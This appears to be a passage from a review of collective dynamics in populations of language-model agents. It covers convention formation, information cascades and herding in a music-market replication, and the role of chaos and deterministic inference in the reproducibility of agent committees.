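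The evidence for this reversal is weaker than it looks. The low-temperature groups used only about seven different words, so an agent could not have held 30 different ones. The lists probably contained repeats, as would happen if every missed agreement added another copy of the word. Part of the slowdown may then come from how the program kept its lists. In addition, the paper's fit across all group sizes shows agreement taking longer at higher temperatures for Phi-3, though with a wide margin of error.

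### Testing the ordering condition

De Nobili and colleagues derived a condition for one word to win when only two, A and B, remain. Some agents have only A, some only B, and some both. The agents with both words decide which side gains:

- When one of them listens to an A supporter, it hears A and joins that side with probability π.
- When one of them speaks to an A supporter, it picks A half the time and joins that side with probability π. The other half of the time it picks B, and A loses a supporter, who either adds B or switches to it completely.
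- When one of them speaks to a B supporter, it picks A half the time, and with probability φ both agents end up with only A.

On average, each A supporter therefore contributes π + π/2 − 1/2 to A's side in meetings with such agents, and each B supporter contributes φ to it. If x and y are the shares of agents with only A and only B, and z is the share with both, the lead of A changes at the speed

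d(x − y)/dt = (z/2)(3π − 2φ − 1)(x − y).

A small lead grows if 3π − 2φ − 1 is above zero. Without false agreements, the listener must recognise a word on its list more than a third of the time. The measured rates give the following values:

| Model and temperature | π | φ | 3π − 2φ − 1 | Groups of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, all temperatures | about 1 | about 0 | about 2 | Agree |
| Llama, 2, early in the run | 0.55 | 0.50 | −0.35 | Make little progress |
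| Llama, 2, later | 0.55 | falling | up to 0.65 | Agree |
| Phi-3, 0.05 | 0.75 | about 0 | 1.25 | Unfinished after 175,000 steps |
| Phi-3, 2 | 0.30 | 0.03 to 0.05 | −0.16 to −0.20 | Agree |

The condition works for Mistral and Llama but seems to fail for Phi-3 at both ends of the temperature range. At a temperature of 2, the groups agreed although the value is negative. The paper gives about −0.1 because it leaves out the few false agreements. De Nobili and colleagues suggest two explanations. The condition is exact only for infinitely large groups, so chance can lead 150 agents to agree despite a weak average pull away from agreement. The rates also change during a run, whereas the derivation treats them as constant. Simulating 150 simple agents with fixed rates of π = 0.30 and φ = 0.04 would help separate the explanations. If those agents also agreed, group size alone would be enough to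 explain the result. The paper identifies Phi-3 at high temperature as the best place to look for larger groups that never agree.

The value is clearly positive at 0.05, yet the runs did not finish. This does not contradict the condition, which gives the direction of change between two words, not how long it takes to clear long lists. The paper plots the unfinished runs as lower bounds on the time to agreement, but its abstract and discussion state that consensus was always reached, which these runs do not support.

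### Where averaging models fail

Older models of consensus often assume that each agent moves to a weighted average of its own opinion and its neighbours'. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) tested this assumption on eight language models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each model received a chat history, written by the experimenter, in which it appeared to have already estimated how likely a claim was. It then read another agent's estimate and gave a new one. Dhayalkar calculated the average answer directly from the token probabilities, so sampling noise did not affect it. The 73,080 measurements covered true claims, common false beliefs and open questions, and four styles of message from the other agent.

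Averaging failed in three ways:

- Depending on the model, 22% to 68% of answers fell outside the range between the two estimates. Models also changed their answers when no other agent had spoken. After allowing for this, the share was 4% to 38%.
- When the estimates differed by at least 30 percentage points, 5% to 24% of answers moved away from the other agent's.
- The average of two agents' estimates, which equal mutual averaging would preserve, shifted by 7 to 25 points per exchange. The wording of the message also changed how much influence it had.

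Small shifts add up, so a group whose average starts at 30% and rises 2 points per round reaches 90% after 30 rounds. For four of the eight models, simulations of 10,000 agents based on the measured responses usually ended with the group believing false claims. Groups of 12 real agents gave similar results for Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, with final estimates of 73% and 79%, though they discussed only two false claims. For the two smallest Qwen models, the starting opinions had almost no effect on the final ones.

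The title of Dhayalkar's paper claims more about networks than the evidence supports. Dhayalkar found that a standard measure of network connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the final average. Classical theory also predicts this when averaging is symmetric, because the starting average determines the value agents agree on and the network affects how quickly they reach it. The prediction that failed was that the starting average determines the final one. The study does not overturn results about speed, such as the finding that a convention can spread around a circle of agents after one mistake but needs many mistakes in a well-mixed group.

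Flint and colleagues and De Marzo and colleagues measured how models respond and calculated group behaviour from those measurements, so their findings do not depend on averaging. Dhayalkar's results support this method. When predicting the next answer in groups of real agents, averaging had errors 1.3 to 4 times as large as those of the measured responses. Results that assume copying has no average effect, including the threshold in Kirman's model, do need caution, because a model that shifts a little with every exchange adds a steady drift.

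Dhayalkar made up to 10% of the group stubborn, meaning permanently confident in the true answer. These agents moved the final average by at most 15 points and often prevented agreement. This does not necessarily contradict the study of conformity, because Dhayalkar's agents met others one at a time, whereas De Marzo and colleagues showed each agent the whole group. A 10% minority would also be well below the tipping point in many of the cases De Marzo and colleagues studied.

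A model's average shift is not enough to predict where its groups will end up. Across all the false claims and starting estimates, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B shifted slightly downwards on average, but their simulated groups moved up and believed the false claims in 83% and 88% of runs. The average includes many combinations of opinions that a group may never reach, so a forecast needs the model's responses to the combinations the group does reach.

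## How early chance events become lasting outcomes

In most of the groups described so far, agents could change their minds, so a group could in principle leave any state it had reached. Other systems keep a running record, such as votes, downloads or citations, which each new agent sees before adding to it. An early choice then stays in the record and influences everyone who comes later.

### The Pólya urn

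The simplest model of such a record is the Pólya urn. It starts with one red and one blue ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour.

The first draw is red or blue with equal probability. If it is red, the urn now holds two red balls and one blue, so the next draw is red with probability 2/3. Two red draws in a row therefore have probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and so do two blue draws. One draw of each colour has probability 1/6 in each order, or 1/3 in total. After two draws, the urn is equally likely to hold one, two or three red balls out of four. The pattern continues, so after 98 draws it is equally likely to hold any number of red balls from 1 to 99.

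In *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, Pemantle (2007) reports that the share of red balls eventually settles at a fixed value in practically every run, which economists call lock-in. That value is random and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so one run may settle at 12% red and the next at 81%. Before the first draw, the distribution of outcomes is known exactly, but nobody can predict where a particular run will settle.

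The share of red settles because each new ball matters less than the one before. The first draw moves the share from 1/2 to 1/3 or 2/3, while a draw from an urn of 1,000 balls moves it by less than 0.1 percentage points. After k draws, the current share accounts for k/(k + 2) of the variance in the final share, which is a third after one draw, 83% after ten and 94% after 30.

The share of red balls in the urn becomes steady, but it is not locally stable. If a share x of the balls is red, the next ball added is red with probability x, so the expected change in the share is zero whatever x is. If someone adds a hundred blue balls, the red share falls and has no tendency to return to its earlier value.

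The urn is equivalent to a queue of agents who each copy one randomly chosen entry in the record. Old choices stay in the record, so the group can settle at any split. In Kirman's model without spontaneous switching, copying ends in full agreement because each new choice replaces an old one.

Friedman's urn removes the random outcome by also adding some balls of the other colour after each draw. Pemantle notes that even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, the share of red approaches one half in every run. But the approach can be extremely slow. With those numbers, the average imbalance in a large urn shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/1001), where n is the number of draws, so halving it takes about 10¹⁵⁰ times as many draws. With nine balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, it takes 32 times as many.

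### Information cascades

The urn's agents copy blindly. Agents who reason carefully about what others know can fix an outcome even sooner.

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people who choose in turn between restaurants A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private hint, all hints are equally reliable, and 99 of them favour B. Suppose the one person whose hint favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers the first one's hint, which cancels her own, so she relies on the 51% and goes to A too. She would have gone there whatever her hint was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. The same holds for everyone after that, and all 100 people go to A, although their hints taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

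Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, define an informational cascade as a situation in which an individual's action does not depend on their private information. In their basic model, agents decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each agent receives a private signal that is right with probability p, and sees earlier agents' actions but not their signals.

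The first agent follows its signal. The second does the same if its signal agrees with the first agent's choice, and otherwise tosses a coin. If the first two choices match, the third agent does best to follow them whatever its own signal, and so does everyone after it. If they differ, they cancel out and the third agent is in the position of the first. The chance that no cascade has begun after two agents is p(1 − p), which is at most a quarter, and after ten agents it is below 0.1%. The cascade is the correct one with probability

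p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)].

For p = 0.7, 75% of groups settle on the right choice and a quarter settle on the wrong one, however large the groups are. If agents could see one another's signals, later agents in a large group would almost always choose correctly. The order of the signals also matters. If the first four are good, good, bad and bad, everyone adopts, but if they arrive in reverse, everyone rejects.

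A long history makes the urn harder to shift, but it doesn't make a cascade more stable, because choices made within a cascade carry no information. The thousandth adopter relies on the same two early choices as the third, so a small shock can end a cascade that looks firmly established. With p = 0.7, an agent who receives a bad signal during an adoption cascade still estimates a 57% chance that adopting is right. If another bad signal of the same quality then becomes public, the estimate falls to 36% and the agent rejects.

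An agent with slightly better information can start a cascade alone if it goes first. The second agent defers to it and so does everyone else, so the group relies on one signal. With p just above 0.7 for the first agent and 0.7 for the others, the group is right about 70% of the time instead of 75%. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) mentions an old remedy used in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, where judges voted in inverse order of seniority. When Xu and colleagues ran debates between language models, the stronger model had a similar influence if it spoke first.

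### Running the same history several times

In a single history, an early accident is hard to distinguish from merit. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the earliest quarter of agents to post received an average of 1,692 upvotes each and the latest quarter received 1.9, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). Early visibility may have attracted further attention, but early agents also had more days to collect votes and may have posted better material.

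*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) got around this problem by creating several histories. In the experiment, known as Music Lab, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants chose without seeing others' choices, and a song's share of downloads in this independent world served as the measure of its appeal. The rest were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds" and saw how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. A first experiment showed the songs in random positions. A second, with its own set of worlds, ranked them by number of downloads, which made the influence stronger.

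To measure how much the worlds differed, Salganik and colleagues took each song's share of downloads in two worlds and calculated the absolute difference. The unpredictability U is the average of this difference over all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs:

U = average over songs i and pairs of worlds (j, k) of |pⱼ(i) − pₖ(i)|.

For the independent world, they split the participants at random into two halves, compared the halves, and averaged the results over 1,000 such splits. U is zero if each song has the same share of downloads in every world. With 48 songs, its maximum is 1/24 (about 0.042), which it reaches when no two worlds have a downloaded song in common. Multiplying U by 24 therefore gives the average share of downloads that would have to move to other songs to make one world match another.

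Unpredictability (U) was higher with social influence than without it, and higher still when the songs were listed in order of popularity. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Because the worlds had the same songs and indistinguishable groups of participants, Salganik and colleagues concluded that knowing more about the songs or the participants would not remove the unpredictability.

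### Thirteen language models choose songs

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with language models. They used 48 newly generated songs, so that none could have appeared in any model's training data, and presented titles and lyrics without audio. Each agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It read all 48 titles, picked four songs, read their lyrics, and said whether it would recommend each one. Every recommendation raised that song's count by one before the next agent began.

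The study covered five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and eight non-reasoning ones. Each model had 17 worlds of its own:

- one independent world of 1,440 agents, who saw no counts;
- eight weak-influence worlds of 720 agents, who saw the counts next to titles in random order;
- eight strong-influence worlds of 720 agents, who saw the counts and a list sorted by them.

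This makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in all. Without counts, U was close to zero for every model because the differences between agents' choices largely averaged out over 720 agents. With counts, U rose for every model. The table gives averages for strong influence and, in brackets, the share of recommendations that would have to move. The row for reasoning models is calculated from the other averages.

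| Models and setting | U without counts | U with strong influence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 non-reasoning, temperature 1.0 | 0.0029 (7%) | 0.0292 (70%) |
| 8 non-reasoning, temperature 0.7 | 0.0028 (7%) | 0.0306 (73%) |
| 5 reasoning | 0.0026 (6%) | 0.015 (37%) |
| All 13, four songs read | 0.0028 (7%) | 0.0239 (57%) |
| All 13, twelve songs read | 0.0016 (4%) | 0.0201 (48%) |

Two worlds of the same non-reasoning model shared less than a third of their recommendations. Showing the counts in a randomly ordered list made all 13 models more unpredictable than people were in the corresponding Music Lab experiment. With the sorted list, people were slightly more unpredictable than the reasoning models GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

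Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 did not reduce the effect. A lower temperature makes each choice less random, but it can also make agents respond more strongly to small differences in counts, and the personas still differ at random. The experiment did not include temperatures near zero. Letting agents read twelve songs instead of four reduced U slightly, but the independent U fell by a larger proportion, so the ratio rose from 8.6 to 13.0.

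U does not measure whether the popular songs were also the appealing ones, and it would be zero even if every world had moved to the same unappealing song. Hashemi and colleagues therefore also calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if a world has the same shares as the independent world and grows as the shares become more different. It averaged about nine times the human value under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Under strong influence, GPT-5 was close to the human value, while Gemma 3 4B had more than eight times that value.

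More capable models tended to be less susceptible. The study compared each model's U, relative to its independent baseline, with its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The rank correlation was −0.73 under strong influence and −0.72 under weak influence. With only 13 models, the effect of capability can't be separated from that of reasoning, because the reasoning models also scored higher on the index, averaging 32.0 compared with 11.4 for the others.

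Differences in taste could also explain part of the gap. Even without counts, the reasoning models concentrated their recommendations on fewer songs. Their Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs are equally popular and close to 1 if only one song is chosen, averaged 0.53, compared with 0.40 for non-reasoning models and 0.19 for people. If a model has strong favourites, an early accident has to overcome a larger difference in appeal, so outcomes may be more similar across its worlds even if the counts influence it just as much.

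### What the first 30 agents determine

Hashemi and colleagues also measured how early the outcome was decided. They correlated each song's share among the first 30 agents in a world (about 4% of the total) with its share among all later agents. For comparison, they correlated the final shares with those in the independent world.

| Population | Weak influence: appeal | Weak influence: first 30 | Strong influence: appeal | Strong influence: first 30 |
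|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Non-reasoning models, average | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.998 |

For all 13 models, under strong influence, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted later popularity better than appeal did. For people, this was true only when the list was sorted by popularity.

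A high correlation between the first 30 agents' recommendations and the final shares does not by itself show that chance decided the outcome. Early agents also tend to recommend appealing songs, which would produce some correlation even if nobody saw the counts. Appeal probably accounts for much of GPT-5's correlation of 0.89, since appeal alone reaches 0.82. It can't explain Gemma 3 4B's result, because there appeal explains only about 1% of the variance in final shares, while the first 30 agents explain more than 99%.

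Forecasts for such a model are nearly worthless before the run but nearly perfect once the first 30 of 720 agents have acted. Those 30 agents are also the easiest for an outsider to influence.

### Whether a wrong lead corrects itself

An early lead does not always last. *Self-correcting dynamics in social influence processes* (2019) describes how a better option can recover. Many people follow the crowd, but some choose what they think is best. Their choices raise the better option's count, which gives others a reason to break from the crowd. In an experiment with people that ran long enough for each trial to converge, the better option won every time. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts showed 12,207 people a set of songs with false counts that inverted the songs' true popularity. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the market as a whole did not stay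 inverted, and the most appealing songs eventually recovered.

To test for correction, Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and checked whether the later half matched the independent ranking more closely. In the original Music Lab data, the later half was closer in 15 of 16 worlds. The average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among language models, the correlation rose in some cases and fell in others, depending on the model and the world, and the average change was close to zero under strong influence.

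The people and the models did different tasks. People listened to music, chose how many songs to try and decided what to download, whereas the agents read lyrics, always four sets of them, and gave recommendations. Hashemi and colleagues say that a human replication with the same materials is needed before anyone can attribute the difference in results to the models. However, one known difference may have made the gap smaller. People strongly preferred songs near the top of a list even when the order was random, and most of the models did not, so part of the human herding under strong influence may have been a response to position and not to popularity. Seeing counts might also make a model favour the top of a list, but the experiment did not test this.

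Results from 720 agents also don't show what would happen after 720,000. If each agent follows the displayed shares with probability w and otherwise chooses by appeal, the gap between a song's share and its appeal shrinks on average as n^(−(1−w)), where n is the number of recommendations so far. The gap always closes eventually, but to halve it, n must grow by a factor of 4 if w = 0.5, 32 if w = 0.8, and about a million if w = 0.95. With w = 0.8, the gap would shrink by only 13% between the middle and the end of a run, which a comparison of the run's two halves could easily miss.

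Correction may also never come, if agents favour the leader more than in proportion to its lead. The curve that De Marzo and colleagues fitted to language models has this property when the pull of the majority, β, is above 1. If each agent chooses once between two options and the counts accumulate, the lead m changes on average by

[tanh(β(m + h)) − m] / n

with each new choice, where h is the model's own leaning. The resting states are the same as in a group whose members keep revising their opinions, so an option that the model disfavours can hold its lead under the same condition on β and h. The difference lies in the noise. When agents keep revising, the random kicks never stop, and a rare escape happens sooner or later. In a growing record each new choice moves the lead by at most about 2/n, so the kicks fade, and a group that has settled on the worse option may stay there forever.

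All of these populations consisted of copies of one model that differed only in persona. A population of different models could respond differently, as could agents that exchange arguments or are rewarded for being right. Hashemi and colleagues expect better models to be less susceptible on simple tasks, but think that harder tasks and incentives to conform could increase susceptibility.

A lasting early lead does no harm if it goes to a good candidate. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026), 100 LLM agents chose whom to work with. Types of agent that were already prominent attracted more connections, and weaker models sometimes became central. Strengthening this feedback improved the group's performance when stronger models were becoming central, and weakening it helped when weaker models were.

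### When the size of a cascade is predictable

Feedback between agents does not always make the result unpredictable. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) simulates networks of 1,000 agents that decide whether to share a political post. A random fraction of the agents share it at the start. The remaining agents each learn how many of the accounts they follow have shared it, and decide again whenever that number rises. All agents used the small model Mistral 7B, and the study covered four posts.

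The researchers first questioned single agents, 200 times for each combination of k, the agent's number of contacts, and m, the number of those contacts who shared the post. The agent's response depended on the number of contacts as well as the fraction m/k. An agent that saw 2 of 10 contacts share a post shared it at most 1% of the time, while one that saw 20 of 100 did so 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post. Equations based on these measurements predicted the average cascade size in the full simulations and the starting fraction at which a post began to reach most of the network. Predictions that ignored the number of contacts were wrong, and the errors were larger in networks where some agents had many more contacts than others.

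This is consistent with the song experiments because the two studies forecast different things. Baumann and Starnini predicted how far one post spreads from a given fraction of starting agents, averaged over 100 runs. Hashemi and colleagues asked which of 48 songs wins in a particular world that starts from nothing. Even for a single post, some runs should be hard to predict. In the sparsest network, a post about gun rights jumped to 73% of the agents once about 1.6% of them shared it at the start. That is 16 agents, so near this point the outcome of one run could depend on which 16 they are.

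## Why removing randomness does not guarantee predictability

An experimenter who fixed the 16 starting agents and every later random draw would get the same cascade in every run, but that cascade might still be hard to forecast. In some systems, a tiny difference in the starting state grows until two runs no longer resemble each other, even though nothing in the system is random. This sensitive dependence on initial conditions is the central feature of chaos, which can also arise among agents that learn at the same time.

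### How small differences grow

The rule x → 4x(1 − x) turns any number between 0 and 1 into another such number. Suppose one run starts at 0.300000 and another at 0.300001. After 10 steps, both are at about 0.043. After 15 steps they are at 0.18 and 0.15, and after 20 steps at 0.94 and 0.03.

A small difference d typically grows like d·e^(λt), where t is time and λ is the divergence rate, often called the Lyapunov exponent. If λ is negative, the difference shrinks. A forecast remains useful until the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate. Setting d·e^(λt) equal to this tolerance and solving for t gives the prediction horizon:

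t = (1/λ) ln(tolerance/d).

For the rule above, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69, so errors double on average with every step. With an initial error of one millionth and a tolerance of 0.1, the horizon is about 17 steps. Each thousandfold improvement in the accuracy of the starting value adds only 10 steps, whereas halving λ would double the horizon. *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability* therefore treats λ as the main limit on forecasts.

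Rounding in the forecaster's computer has the same effect as a measurement error. *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) uses a version of the formula in which d is the accuracy of the computation. Even with a perfectly known starting value, a computer that keeps 16 digits can follow the rule above for only about 50 steps. Weather forecasts are similarly limited. In the middle latitudes they now have skill for about ten days, and knowing the present state of the atmosphere ten times as accurately would extend this by at most five days.

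The long-run statistics of a chaotic system can still be easy to predict. From almost any starting value, the rule spends one third of its steps below 0.25, one third between 0.25 and 0.75, and one third above 0.75. Even without noise, only this distribution is predictable, not the course of a single run.

According to *Predictability in Systems with Many Characteristic Times*, the horizon formula is only a first approximation. The error's growth rate varies during a run, and exponential growth can take some time to begin. If the initial error or the tolerance is large, the horizon may be unrelated to λ. This is a concern for language models because the smallest possible change to a text is one token, which may already be a large disturbance.

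### Identical committees, different wording

In a language model, a small difference can stay hidden for some time. *Chaos in reason* (2026) compared two nearly identical runs of a reasoning model. As long as both runs chose the same tokens, the distance between their internal states shrank and the estimated divergence rate, λ, was negative. Once a token differed, the distance jumped and the estimate became positive. These jumps prevented a reliable overall estimate of λ.

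A group of models might correct such differences or enlarge them. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) tested this in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, using committees of five agents that discussed a policy question for 20 rounds. The 12 scenarios covered immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance, and each offered three options. In every round, each agent read the scenario, a table of the committee's positions and the last 15 arguments. It then wrote its own argument and stated how strongly it preferred each option.

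In one experiment, all agents ran on the small model Qwen2.5-7B at temperature 0, with fixed hardware and software settings. Exact reruns gave identical results. The researchers then prepared 20 versions of each scenario, including the original, ten rewordings and nine reformatted versions. They checked by hand that the facts and options stayed the same.

The committees' average preferences moved apart over the rounds in nearly all scenarios, and the final decision often changed. Shimao and colleagues measured this effect on decisions as fragility, which is one minus the share of versions that led to the most common decision. A fragility of 0.6 means that the most common decision won in only 8 of the 20 versions. With three options, the maximum is about two thirds. Fragility was especially high in four scenarios, one each on health, income, speech and climate.

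Some of this variation was present before the agents exchanged any arguments. As a baseline, the researchers had the same models judge each version once, independently. Fragility was often lower in these independent judgments than after a full discussion, especially in the health, income and climate scenarios. Discussion therefore tended to increase differences that the rewording had already caused.

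The agents read the reworded scenario again in every round, so a rewording that slightly favours one option would keep pushing the committee towards it. The committees could then move apart even if nothing amplified the initial difference, so the test does not isolate sensitive dependence.

### How fast deployed committees diverge

Shimao and colleagues also tested commercial models at temperature 0 on the providers' servers, where they could not control every source of variation. They ran each committee about 20 times with identical settings and measured the average distance between the runs' preferences in each round. They estimated λ as the slope of the logarithm of this distance over rounds 3 to 20. The distance doubles every ln 2/λ rounds. The table shows the results for one health scenario.

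| Committee | λ per round | Doubling time | Growth from round 3 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 31 rounds | 1.5 times |
| One model, with roles | 0.0541 | 13 rounds | 2.5 times |
| Different models, no roles | 0.0947 | 7 rounds | 5.0 times |
| Different models, with roles | 0.0519 | 13 rounds | 2.4 times |

Assigning roles made committees of one model diverge faster but made mixed committees diverge more slowly. One role was the chair, which combined the arguments. Removing this role lowered the estimated rate of divergence in all five scenarios where the researchers tried it, although the evidence was strong in only two.

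At the lowest rate, the distance between runs would not double within the discussion. Some of these rates could arise without amplification, because the servers can introduce new random differences in every round. If each run took an independent random step per round, the distance between runs would grow in proportion to √t. Fitting a slope to this growth over rounds 3 to 20 gives about 0.051 per round, which is close to two of the measured rates and well above the lowest. Only the mixed committee without roles clearly diverged faster. Shimao and colleagues also consider these runs weaker evidence of amplification than the deterministic experiment, but the runs do show that temperature 0 did not make the committees repeatable.

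*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) gives another reason why runs can differ at temperature 0. Each of its simulations had different starting conditions, and interaction between the models could preserve or amplify those differences.

Even if the committees do amplify small differences, that would not prove they are chaotic. In the convention model, two groups that start just on either side of an even split also move apart exponentially at first, but each then settles at its own attractor, where small disturbances fade. In a chaotic system, small disturbances keep growing however long the system has been running. An experimenter could distinguish the two cases by disturbing committees again late in the discussion. Shimao and colleagues do not claim that they have proved chaos or that all committees are unstable.

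### The effect of memory

A shorter memory reduced the divergence. Normally, each agent saw the last 15 arguments, or three rounds' worth. Cutting this to three arguments lowered λ in all four scenarios tested, and cutting it to one lowered λ in both scenarios where the researchers tried that. Repeatedly using earlier arguments is therefore one likely way that differences grow, though some committees still diverged with a short memory.

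Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, found a similar effect in a single model. GPT-4o mini continued its own text for 30 steps, and Kaplanski inserted new text at one step. Kaplanski then measured whether the insertion moved the run out of its original cluster of similar texts and whether the run was still outside it at the end.

- When the model saw only the latest 12,000 characters, an insertion of 400 tokens had this lasting effect in about 36% of runs.
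- When it saw the full history, the share passed 50% at about 400 tokens and reached 75% to 80% at 1,500.

With the shorter memory, the inserted text usually dropped out of memory before the run ended. Kaplanski also compared pairs of runs without an insertion, and about 35% of these pairs ended in different clusters because of random sampling alone. A test that ignored this baseline would overstate the effect of the insertion.

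Feeding a model's output back to it does not always enlarge differences. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) found that a model's repeated paraphrases of a text converged towards a stable meaning. Stability therefore depends on the task as well as on the memory.

### Following one changed token

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) followed up the committee study in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*. They disturbed a discussion only once, which avoids having agents reread a changed scenario. They replayed a recorded committee discussion about health financing, again with Qwen2.5-7B at temperature 0. At one chosen token, they shifted the model's internal state, then let the model continue normally. The shifts ranged from a thousandth of the internal state's size to its full size.

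A shift was more likely to change the text when the model was close to choosing a different token. When the two most probable tokens were nearly tied, the text changed within the next ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials (11.8%). When one token was clearly ahead, it changed in none of 2,560. Without the two largest shifts, the text changed in 142 of 3,840 trials with a near tie (3.7%) and in none of the 1,920 with a clear leader. Shifts in a direction designed to narrow the gap between the top two tokens changed the text in 43% of trials, compared with 2.5% for shifts designed to widen it.

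The same pattern appeared in five other policy scenarios, where the text changed in 542 of 3,640 trials at near-ties and in 3 of 1,820 at clear-cut choices. Islam and colleagues also found that rounding errors affect the output mainly when two tokens are nearly tied.

A changed token often had no effect on the committee's decision. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai continued 15 of the changed runs to the end of the discussion. The text stayed different in all of them, but in 11 neither the preferences nor the decision changed. Only the preferences changed in one run, and the final decision changed in three. As a control, they replayed the discussion without a shift, and all 16 continuations matched the original exactly.

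These results show that one token can change a committee's decision, but not how often this happens in practice. The researchers selected the 15 runs because their text had already changed, and the artificial shifts do not imitate the errors of real servers. All 5,120 trials at near-ties came from five agent turns in one scenario. The researchers also did not test one model working alone, so the experiment cannot show whether a committee is more sensitive.

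### The dispute over deterministic inference

Deterministic inference, in which identical inputs give identical outputs, is useful for debugging and audit, as the follow-up study illustrates. The researchers could attribute a changed decision to a single shift only because the rest of the discussion was identical. An engineer investigating a failure could likewise replay the run, change one message and see whether the failure disappears.

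Thinking Machines Lab gives a further reason from reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own answers. The software that generates the answers and the software that trains the model often calculate slightly different probabilities, so the model effectively learns from the answers of a slightly different model. In the lab's experiment, the reward collapsed partway through training when nothing corrected for this mismatch, but training went smoothly without any correction when the two calculations matched exactly.

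*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* adds two uses for deterministic inference: multi-agent systems and tests in which one model grades another. It also points out that even outputs that don't depend on server load can still change when an operator divides the model among a different number of processors.

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue against making deterministic inference the normal way to deploy and evaluate models. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and a single deterministic answer hides the rest. They distinguish three goals:

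- **Bitwise determinism** means that every run gives exactly the same output.
- **Distributional reproducibility** means that different outputs keep occurring with the same frequencies.
- **Semantic stability** means that the meaning or the result of the task stays the same, even if the wording varies.

The deterministic committees of Shimao and colleagues achieved the first goal without the third, since harmless changes of wording could alter their decisions.

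Joshi and colleagues are particularly concerned about rare failures. Suppose a model's answer to a certain prompt is safe at temperature 0 but harmful 1% of the time when sampled at a higher temperature. A test at temperature 0 will never find the problem, however often the tester repeats it. The chance of at least one harmful answer in 16 independent samples at the higher temperature is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. Groups of agents make many calls in a single run. Five agents speaking for 20 rounds produce 100 messages, and if each message had an independent 1% chance of a serious error, about 63% of runs would contain at least one.

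The calculation is sound, but the paper provides little evidence of how large the hidden risk is in real models. In its tables, stronger models have more hidden risk and more correct solutions that a single deterministic answer misses, but the captions describe these results as simulated.

Joshi and colleagues disagree with supporters of deterministic inference less than their paper's title suggests. They accept it for debugging, for checking that an update has not broken anything and for exact reinforcement learning. They mainly criticize tests that look at only one answer, and deterministic software does not require such tests. A tester can keep the temperature above zero and run the system with many recorded seeds. The runs show how often each outcome occurs, and an engineer can replay any failed run from its seed. With 300 seeds, the chance of seeing at least one instance of a failure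 that occurs in 1% of runs is about 95%.

Using temperature 0 in deployment as well would not remove the need for repeated tests. Each exact prompt would have a fixed answer, but users would word the same request in different ways, and some wordings could lead to failures. The tester would then have to try many wordings of each request.

### When noise makes a chaotic system more regular

Removing noise can even make a system more sensitive to small differences. In 1983, Matsumoto and Tsuda simulated a simple model of the Belousov–Zhabotinsky chemical reaction, which can behave chaotically. With very weak noise, nearby trajectories diverged on average, but with stronger noise they converged. They called this effect noise-induced order, and researchers later observed it in experiments on the reaction itself.

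Simulations of chaotic systems contain rounding errors, so they could not prove that the effect was real. *Existence of Noise Induced Order, a Computer Aided Proof* (Galatolo, Monge and Nisoli, 2017) proved it for the original model by calculating strict limits on the errors. The state of the model is a number between 0 and 1, and each step adds a random number from a range of width ξ. At ξ = 0.0000873, the divergence rate is between 0.083 and 0.090, so small differences double about every eight steps. At ξ = 0.0086, it is about −0.60, so small differences shrink by about 45% per step.

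The effect occurs because the model enlarges differences in some states and shrinks them in others. Without noise, it spends enough time in the enlarging states for differences to grow overall. Nisoli (2020), in *How does noise induce order?*, showed that noise can make a system visit the shrinking states more often. One family of examples uses the rule x → 2|x|^α − 1 for numbers between −1 and 1. If strong noise spreads the state evenly over this range, the average divergence rate is

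ln(2α) − (α − 1).

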